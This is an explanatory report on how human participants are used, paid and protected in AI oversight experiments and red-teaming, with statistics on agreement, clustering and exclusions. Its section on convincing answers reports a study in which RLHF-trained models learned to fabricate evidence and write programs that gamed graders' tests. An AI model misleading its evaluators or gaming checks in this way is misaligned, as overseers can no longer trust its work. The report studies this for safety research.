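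Researchers testing any kind of AI help should therefore compare how accurately people judge the cases the AI gets wrong, with and without that help. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on an AI more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

### Convincing answers and too little time

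Training can also make an AI's errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF, which trains a model to win people's approval, makes the model more accurate or only more convincing. They compared two small models before and after RLHF, one answering questions about long stories and the other writing programs. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to check each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program.

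After training, the graders approved more answers, but the models were hardly any more accurate.

| Task and training signal | Graders' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers that graders approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, trained on ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
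| Programs, trained to pass two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers about the stories, and to write faulty programs that passed the graders' tests. Nobody had instructed them to mislead people. A developer who looked only at the approval rates would have thought training had worked.

The main reason for caution is the three-minute time limit. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 15 minutes of reading, so graders didn't have time to read one properly. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on more than 40% of the two-option story questions, not much better than guessing. The experiment shows what can happen when people check difficult work in a hurry, as is common in commercial rating, but it can't show that careful graders would be fooled.

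Wen and colleagues also deliberately used a weak training signal for the programs. Graders in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This signal matched graders' verdicts almost as well as graders matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so it imitated human approval reasonably well. Real developers use more varied signals and much larger models, though, so the size of the effect may differ for them. Wen and colleagues also disclose that they first concentrated on a different set of questions and later reweighted the results.

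The finding that graders became confidently wrong is less reliable, because the payment scheme rewarded overconfidence. For each program, graders earned $9 if they were right and certain, $4 if right and 75% confident, $2 if 50% confident, $2 if wrong and 75% confident, and $1 if wrong and certain. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by choosing 50%. Wen and colleagues say they wanted to discourage people from choosing 50%, and warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Researchers who want honest confidence ratings need a scoring rule like the one Michael and colleagues used.

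Later work suggests that more time alone wouldn't be enough for people to catch convincing errors. Recchia and colleagues' participants had about 20 minutes and internet access, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. Those answers came from a standard model with no special training to persuade graders, so this study and the earlier one don't test the same thing.

During training, a developer can have experts check a random sample of the answers that ordinary graders approved, with no time limit. If the graders' approval rate rises while the experts find no improvement, the model is probably learning to please the graders.

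### Careless answers and answers from a chatbot

Careless participants leave fairly obvious signs, such as very short completion times, the same answer to every question, or wrong answers about the instructions. Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone in their first experiment who averaged less than two minutes a question or failed more than three comprehension checks. They set both limits in advance, so they could not choose exclusions that improved the result. A researcher should also report exclusions for each group. If a tedious condition makes more participants careless, excluding them leaves that group unusually patient compared with the others.

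These checks don't catch a participant who gives the task to an AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Software can also wait two minutes before answering, so slow responses and correct answers to comprehension questions are no longer good evidence that a person did the work. Westwood's result doesn't show how many participants use such software.

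Hidden AI use can distort the main comparison in an oversight experiment. Suppose people are right 50% of the time alone and 70% with a new oversight method, and a chatbot is right 80% of the time. If a quarter of the unaided group secretly copy the chatbot's answers, that group will score 57.5%, and the method's measured benefit will fall from 20 points to 12.5. Copied answers also repeat the chatbot's errors, which hides the corrections people could have made. Shi and colleagues don't know how far this affected their unaided raters. One set of instructions prohibited outside help, but the others they inspected didn't clearly state whether people could search the web.

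A puzzle that AI can't solve is only a temporary way to detect participants who use AI. Recchia and colleagues included a game-like logic puzzle designed to be too hard for GPT-4. Some honest people can't solve it, and newer models may well be able to, so anyone using such a test should try it on current models just before the study begins.

Checking how people work is probably more useful than checking their answers. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues prohibited chatbots and had participants record their screens during the research. Recording makes cheating harder, although a participant could still use a second device. At 20 minutes per question, 106 people answering 48 questions each produce about 1,700 hours of recordings, so a team would have to review a random sample. Watching 5% would take about 85 hours. Recordings can capture private messages and other personal information,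 so participants need to know they will be recorded before they agree to take part.

Another safeguard is to hire people who have already done good work. Recchia and colleagues chose their freelancers from people who had completed a smaller version of the task, but at least one participant still handed the job to someone else, which the rules permitted. For a small study, a live video session is the best way to check that the right person is doing the work.

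Researchers can also look for a chatbot's characteristic mistakes in participants' answers. They first give the questions to several popular models and to a few people working under supervision. If the unsupervised participants give one model's unusual wrong answers much more often than the supervised people did, some of them have probably used that model. This can reveal a problem in the group, but it isn't strong enough evidence to refuse any one person's pay.

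#### Faults caused by the researcher

Some answers look careless or missing because of a researcher's mistake. One set of items in Shi and colleagues' study asked for four true-or-false judgements at once, and the software accepted only one way of writing the answers. It silently dropped 25.8% of the ratings from unaided raters, but only 0.08% from raters using the method with smaller questions, because that method's form allowed fewer ways of writing an answer. Most of the method's apparent advantage on those items came from this error. The researchers corrected the software and recovered 1,376 ratings.

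They also found that older data had given some unaided panels more than seven raters, while the assisted panels had about three. Larger panels tend to be more accurate when they vote, so the unaided condition looked better than it was, and AI help appeared to do harm when it hadn't. Counting the usable ratings per item in each condition would have revealed both faults, and researchers should do this before looking at any results.

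### When raters disagree about harm

Researchers usually check harm ratings by measuring how often raters agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because people who rate almost everything as harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa statistics correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 10% of replies as harmful and agree on 88% of replies. By chance alone, they would both choose "harmless" 81% of the time and both choose "harmful" 1% of the time, which gives 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33. If each had marked half the replies as harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. Researchers should publish the raw agreement and the share of replies rated harmful along with kappa, because kappa alone doesn't show how often the raters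 agreed or how many replies they rated harmful.

Low agreement can mean that raters were careless, that the instructions were unclear, or that people have different standards. Anthropic's crowdworkers and reviewers had a kappa of 0.32 and no definition of harm to follow. To tell these causes apart, a researcher can ask each rater to score some replies again a few days later. Raters who contradict their own earlier scores are probably tired, rushed or unsure of the scale. Raters whose own scores stay consistent but who disagree with one another probably have different standards, as people inside and outside a targeted group may. Averaging their scores would hide a real disagreement, so the researcher should publish the distribution of ratings.

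High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Shi and colleagues used reference answers to test how well agreement among raters distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. Agreement scored only 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also describe an item on which all three unaided raters chose the reference answer and all three raters with Top-N chose the other one. If raters share an AI assistant, or secretly use the same chatbot, their agreement may only show that they received the same advice.

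### Many attacks from few people

A red-teaming campaign may report thousands of attacks, but attacks by one person, like answers from one judge, tend to resemble one another. A skilled red-teamer succeeds often, and most people return to topics and methods they know. The correlation between results from the same person, written ρ, measures this similarity. If each person makes m attacks, the design effect is

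1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the number of independent attacks that would estimate the average success rate equally precisely. For 1,000 attacks from 50 people, m is 20. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 attacks are equivalent to about 208 independent ones. If 20% of the attacks succeeded, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about ±2.5 percentage points, but the correct margin is about ±5.4.

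More attacks from the same people add very little. Doubling the campaign to 2,000 attacks from the same 50 people raises the effective number from 208 to only 227, and further attacks could never raise it above 250. Spreading the original 1,000 attacks over 100 people would raise it to 357. A developer with a fixed number of paid hours should therefore hire more people for fewer hours each, which also limits each person's exposure to harmful material.

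The formula assumes that everyone makes the same number of attacks, which is rarely true. When the numbers differ, m becomes the sum of the squares of each person's number of attacks, divided by the total number of attacks. At Anthropic in 2022, about 50 of the 324 workers made some 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Treating the workers within each of those two groups as equally active gives an m of about 504. Anthropic did not report ρ. If it was 0.2, the attacks carried as much information as about 380 independent ones, and if it was 0.05, about 1,490. This correction applies to claims about how often attacks succeed, and the attacks could still be very useful for finding faults or training a model.

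Judgements in oversight experiments cluster by question as well as by person. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters using Top-N were right 46.7% of the time on one set of 240 factual questions. Treating the 720 ratings as independent would give a range of about 43% to 50%. The researchers instead drew repeated random samples of questions and raters, and got a range of 36% to 60%. Recchia and colleagues statistically modelled differences between people and between questions, and found that the questions differed much more. An experiment like theirs would therefore gain more from extra questions than from extra participants.

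### Which faults better conditions would fix

Poor conditions give people reasons to do worse work. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for a session they expected to take an hour. Someone who finished in half the time would earn the equivalent of $30 an hour, whatever the quality of their answers. A fixed payment like this rewards both rushing and using a chatbot. Wen and colleagues' three-minute limit makes careful checking impossible, even for someone who wants to do it.

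Better conditions are much less certain to make people more accurate. In Shi and colleagues' data, the kinds of help that made people spend much longer on an item did not consistently improve their accuracy, though people may have spent the extra time reading the AI's suggestions. Raising the time limit to two minutes in Parrish and colleagues' pilots did not consistently improve accuracy either. Neither result rules out a benefit from a really generous limit.

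Recchia and colleagues' second experiment is the best evidence on which problems with participants' judgements remain under good conditions. Participants had given written consent, were well paid and had weeks to finish, yet they still became more confident in wrong answers. Bonuses for correct answers didn't remove this problem, although they may have helped with another. In the first wave, people who received GPT-4's research lists did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% and 74%). In the second wave, which added the $15 bonuses, the difference disappeared. However, the researchers had also changed the instructions and allowed people to stop early, and the second wave had only 39 people, so the bonuses may not be the reason.

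Deference and shared errors therefore seem likely to persist even when participants are treated well. Honest disagreement about harm will persist too, and better pay won't make one person's attacks independent of each other. Careless answers and secret chatbot use probably depend more on conditions, but none of these studies tested this by varying pay and time separately. Shi and colleagues' study had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure, and its results can't show whether this affected people's answers.

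Researchers could test how time limits and payment affect judgements by randomly assigning judges to short or generous time limits, and to payment per item or by the hour. All judges would see the same AI answers, including enough wrong ones to measure how often judges accept them. Suppose judges with short limits accepted 60% of the wrong answers and judges with generous limits accepted 45%. The short limits would then account for 15 percentage points, which the researchers could remove by allowing more time. Reducing the remaining 45% would require a different method of oversight, such as hiding the AI's verdict until the judge has answered.

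## Giving participants a say and reporting how they were treated

Longer time limits and fairer pay would improve participants' working conditions, but researchers would still decide what to test, what counts as harm and what to do with the results. Several proposals, which a study could adopt separately, would change participants' role by making their own performance the main result, or by giving them influence over the study or the terms of their work.

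### Measuring people and AI together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that most people in safety tests act only as outside assessors. Google, for example, asked experts to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts' verdicts don't show whether a novice could have acted on the answers. Red-teaming leaves a similar gap, because an exercise usually ends once the harmful text appears and rarely includes people who attempt the same task with only a search engine.

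Vaccaro and colleagues would instead measure harmful capability uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model beyond what ordinary tools already provide. They recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with web search and other common resources, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Without the AI-alone condition, someone who merely passed on the model's output would look like a skilled collaborator. They then calculate two ratios:

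U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

Here HAI is how well people perform with the AI, H is how well people perform alone, and AI is how well the model performs alone. If U is above 1, the AI helped people. If S is above 1, people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

Shi and colleagues ran all three conditions on judging tasks. Raters were right on 62.5% of items alone and 64.5% when Gemini split each item into smaller questions. Gemini alone was right on about 63.4%. U is therefore about 1.03 and S about 1.02, a small gain on both ratios. These ratios aren't enough to evaluate the help, because they don't show that raters corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors with it than without it.

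The same data support keeping people involved. Raters' errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Gemini's and Claude Sonnet's errors did with each other (0.60), so a person could correct more of a model's errors than a second model could. But it is hard to know when to trust the person. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters. Even the best rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's was, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better source alone.

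U is also unstable when few people succeed unaided. Suppose 1 of 50 novices completes a dangerous task alone and 5 of 50 complete it with AI. U is 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. If one more unaided novice had succeeded, U would be 2.5. If none had, U would be infinite, which they treat as a sign that the AI has created a new capability. Researchers should publish both success rates with the ratio and recruit far more than 50 people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting a real effect. To reach that, a study comparing success rates of 2% and 10% would need roughly 220 people in each group.

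The most serious objection is that nobody should ask participants to practise making weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and propose safe substitute tasks, which researchers would first check against similar tasks. They suggest that performance on a substitute should, at a minimum, explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on those similar tasks. A substitute that only just passed would leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence about the dangerous task.

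In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want researchers to also evaluate how people and AI do useful work together. They argue that tests of whether an AI can beat a person steer developers towards replacing people. In one study they cite, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when the model did most of the writing. Kulveit and colleagues would measure the quality of the work, what people learned, how much mental effort they needed and whether they felt in control.

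These experiments are slower and more expensive than automated tests, partly because researchers need ethics approval and have to recruit people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that most versions of a model don't need to be tested this way. They say developers could use automated tests for basic screening and AI stand-ins for people while improving a design, then bring in real participants before deployment. They acknowledge that the stand-ins probably fail to reproduce people's fatigue, emotions, biases and variety.

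They also suggest that the human labour could be "crowdsourced or supplied in a commoditized way". This would reduce costs, but it treats participants as interchangeable supplies. Making people central to the measurement gives them no control over the study, and in an uplift trial it can increase the demands on them. The proposal is a good way to improve the evidence, but participants would need separate protections.

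### Letting affected groups define the harm

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes involving affected people before testing begins. They would work with the evaluators to choose the problem, set goals and consider what would happen if nobody did the evaluation. They would also help turn vague terms such as "abusive" into definitions that testers can apply. Red-teamers would then look for failures, and field tests would measure how often those failures occur in normal use. The paper cites a process from the UK's Alan Turing Institute that starts by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm.

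The main argument for this is that outsiders may not recognise a harm, which is the reason Weidinger and colleagues gave for matching raters to targeted groups. The prejudice in Kim and colleagues' study is easy to miss because it can pass for a fair judgement of merit. But family income and where people live also affect who gets into a prestigious university, and some applicants turn down a place for family or financial reasons.

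The definition of harm can also decide the result. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that a stereotype can be harmful even when accurate, because repeating it reinforces a group's low status. But many of their participants rated data-based arguments as safe. A developer using the participants' standard would count fewer successful attacks than one using the stricter definition from the research. Agreeing on a definition beforehand would let readers know whose standard the success rate reflects, though it would not prove either side right.

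Kim and colleagues have tried part of this proposal. Participants chose which chatbot to attack and judged how harmful its replies were, but the researchers had already chosen the stereotype and the task. The study measured how taking part affected the participants, but not whether their judgements led a developer to change anything.

People who have already suffered from a prejudice may reasonably object to doing more work to fix a company's product, especially for free. One option is for them to serve as advisers, who define a harm and decide which situations to test without writing attacks or reading hundreds of replies. The developer should pay them as it would any other consultant, and should not assume that an adviser will also agree to red-team.

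A few advisers can't speak for everyone in their group. A developer could ask two separate panels to draft definitions of harm, then publish any important differences. If the panels disagree about whether accurate but demeaning statements count as harmful, the developer can report the success rate under both definitions.

Consultation may also change nothing. A developer could show how much influence its advisers had by publishing its planned tests and release criteria before meeting them, then listing each recommendation and how it responded. If the developer adopted only two of 12 recommendations, both about wording, readers would know that the advisers had little effect. Requiring a written response before release would give advisers some leverage, but only a right to delay the release would give them real power over it.

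### Opening red-teaming to the public

People have long disagreed about how far the public should take part in technical decisions. In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that ordinary citizens lacked the time and knowledge to judge every public issue, so experts should do much of the judging. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts can't know what people need unless people tell them. Both arguments apply to AI. Most people can't explain why a model failed, but they may know much better than its developer how the failure would affect their own lives.

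Public red-teaming can show developers what to fix and help a community decide whether and how to use AI. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, members of the public attacked models from leading developers in an event the White House supported. Organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, held a smaller event in February 2024 that combined attacks with discussion of everyday uses of AI in Black communities.

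These purposes need different measures. A developer looking for faults can count the new ones and check later whether it fixed them. A community event might do better to ask participants what they learned and whether they would use the model differently. The number of visitors or attacks is a poor measure for either purpose. Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of attacks at DEF CON with those in other exercises, which shows what the event covered but not whether it influenced anyone.

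Critics can fairly say that companies get free labour, useful data and good publicity from these events. Participants may not realise that their prompts are valuable, or that a company could keep the prompts for training. Organisers can pay participants, explain what the company will keep, and require the company to tell them which faults it fixed. If a company refuses all three, the event is still educational, but the organisers shouldn't present it as public oversight.

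Beginners may also find an event overwhelming, or discover only the most familiar faults. Training helps with both problems, but it could teach everyone to look for the same things. A sensible compromise is to let people explore freely at first, then offer training and a second session. Organisers could compare the faults found in each session to see which kinds training helped people find and which it discouraged them from looking for.

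Even a well-run event attracts people with the time and confidence to attend, so although it can add to what a developer knows, it can't show that the public as a whole accepts a model's risks.

### Treating red-teamers as skilled workers

A red-teamer who finds a new kind of fault does creative and technical work, often anonymously and under secrecy terms that the developer wrote. Developers could credit red-teamers for their findings and offer them a contract that guarantees paid hours and the right to refuse topics. Red-teamers could also choose representatives to negotiate for them, which would help those who can't risk complaining alone.

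The paper by Shi and colleagues has an appendix describing what each of its 23 authors did, including who built the rating platform's login system. The raters supplied every human judgement, but the paper reports them only as a total. This difference is partly justified, because choosing an answer isn't the same as designing a study, and raters may want privacy. A participant who discovers an important new fault has a stronger claim to credit, and a developer can ask them privately whether they want to be named.

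The evidence for giving red-teamers a collective voice is indirect. Ren and colleagues described junior red-teamers who had little authority, and reported that managers at one firm in China stopped attacks that had exposed a serious flaw. A recognised representative might have been able to challenge the order to stop. A developer could test the idea by measuring, before and after a team gains a representative, how often people refuse topics, how many leave and how many serious faults they report.

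Secure jobs could make red-teamers more dependent on the developer and less willing to embarrass it. A permanent team may also develop shared habits and miss faults that newcomers would notice. Developers can reduce these risks by continuing to hire outsiders and by letting red-teamers report serious faults to someone outside the product team.

A bigger difficulty is that better contracts may reach only the experts developers compete to hire. A crowdworker who does one session has little bargaining power, and US labour law doesn't protect collective bargaining by independent contractors. The actors' union that Pendse and colleagues suggest as a model works partly because its members keep working in the same industry. For occasional workers, minimum terms set by the platform would probably help more than a professional body that few of them would join.

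### When participants can't know everything

Giving participants a say can conflict with the need to keep some of them uninformed. Carro and colleagues had some judges join an online chat after reading a debate, without telling them who or what they would be talking to. In one condition, the judges talked to other people, with one of the paper's authors coordinating. In another, they talked to two AI models, each given an invented identity and told to defend one of the statements.

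The concealment could have mattered, since people may trust an argument less if they know an AI wrote it, but it also made a full explanation afterwards more important. Many judges finished more certain without clearly being better informed. Their average confidence rose from 63 out of 100 before the debate to 76 after the chat with the AI models, while their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.1%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

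Judges can't approve in advance the details a study has to hide from them, but other people can review those details on their behalf. A researcher could pay several people who had taken part in similar studies to read the full plan, including the concealed parts, and raise objections. These reviewers could not then act as judges. After the study, the researcher would tell the judges everything that had been concealed, ask whether they would still have agreed to take part, and let them withdraw their data. If many said they would have refused, the researcher should change the next study.

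For studies with secret findings, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes run a secure register, where researchers deposit their plans and independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. An institute could also admit a participants' representative under the same secrecy rules. The representative could check figures on pay, withdrawals and distress without learning how an attack worked, and the developer could publish them even if it kept the attacks secret.

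### What to report

The following checklist applies to both red-teaming and oversight experiments.

| Item | What to report | How it affects the reading of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Which board approved or exempted the study, or that none did | Shows whether anyone independent checked the risks, but not whether the findings are right |
| Consent | What people agreed to, and what researchers concealed | People who expect false statements may be more suspicious than ordinary users |
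| Warnings | The wording, and when people saw it | A vague warning may cause people to quit midway, while a specific one may put some off before they start |
| Pay | Median pay per hour actually worked, with any bonuses | Low or fixed pay can encourage rushing |
| Recruitment | Where people came from, and how many applied | Shows which people the result describes |
| Instructions | The exact wording, or a detailed description if it is dangerous | Readers can't compare attack success rates without it |
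| Exclusions | The number and reasons in each condition | Removing careless or unusually able people can change a comparison |
| Withdrawals | How many left, when, and whether they were paid | The people most affected by the task may be missing |
| Distress | How and when researchers measured it, and how many people needed help | Shows the human cost of a finding, and whether distress may have altered people's ratings |
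| Data use | Who may keep, publish or train on the data | Affects what people were willing to write, and whether others can check the analysis |

Advertised pay can differ a lot from actual pay. Anyone who took 90 minutes to complete Shi and colleagues' $15 session earned $10 an hour. Kim and colleagues' flat fee came to between $15.20 and $19 an hour, depending on the session's length. Reports should give actual pay separately for each condition. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it averaged £17.50 an hour for judges who discussed the debate with people and £10.40 for those who discussed it with AI models. If one group had worked more carefully, pay could have been part of the reason.

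Papers should report exclusions in the same detail. Carro and colleagues removed about 27% of the people they recruited, some for careless work and others at random to balance the groups. Random removal shouldn't bias a comparison much, but removing people for careless work can, so readers need to know how many people were removed from each condition for each reason.

Withdrawals can make a result far less certain than its margin of error suggests. Suppose 100 people start judging debates, 80 finish, and 48 of those (60%) choose the right answer. Accuracy among all 100 would have been 48% if everyone who left had chosen wrong, and 68% if they had all chosen right. The true figure is probably somewhere between, but readers can't calculate this range unless they know that 20 people left.

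### What three studies from 2026 disclose

Carro and colleagues state that the University of Buenos Aires ethics committee approved their studies and that all participants gave informed consent. Shi and colleagues report that they had no ethics review and no explicit consent procedure. Their materials also contained no content warnings or notices about privacy or data use, although some tasks dealt with deception and potentially harmful actions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge these omissions as limitations.

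Kim and colleagues' red-teaming study is included in the table for comparison.

| | Shi and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information at the start | Task descriptions and instructions | Purpose, length, confidentiality and conditions for taking part | Advertisement warned of offensive content about participants' education |
| Pay | $15 for an estimated hour | Averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the condition | $38 for 120 to 150 minutes |
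| Recruitment | Prolific's pool for AI tasks | Prolific users with English as a first language and 95% approval | Two Korean online forums, with 117 people interested |
| People in the results | 416 of 422 contributors | 507 of about 690 | 20 people selected |
| Exclusions | Complete rejection counts unavailable | Failed checks, fast completion and random balancing | Seven applicants with signs of trauma |
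| Leaving early | No information for participants, and no complete count | Conditions explained at the start | Full pay for stopping, and one person stopped early |

Shi and colleagues' apparently excellent retention rate, 416 of 422, counts only contributors whose data reached the platform's records. Without complete figures for recruitment, withdrawals and rejections, nobody can tell how many people started or why some left. Carro and colleagues kept a smaller share of the people they recruited, but readers can better judge from their figure how much selection took place.

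The Common Rule may not have covered Shi and colleagues' study, so the lack of ethics review doesn't show that they broke a rule. But a review board could have asked for a consent page and a content warning, which would have taken very little effort to add.

Data sharing involves a harder trade-off between letting others check the research and protecting participants' privacy. Carro and colleagues published their data and code, so other researchers can check their calculations. Shi and colleagues kept the ratings private to protect raters' anonymity, which limits such checks. They stored the ratings with participants' Prolific identifiers, but could have replaced the identifiers with random codes and kept the key separately. Most of the ratings are choices from fixed answers, which reveal much less about a person than red-teamers' written attacks do. With participants' consent, the researchers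 could probably have published a version of the ratings with little risk to privacy.
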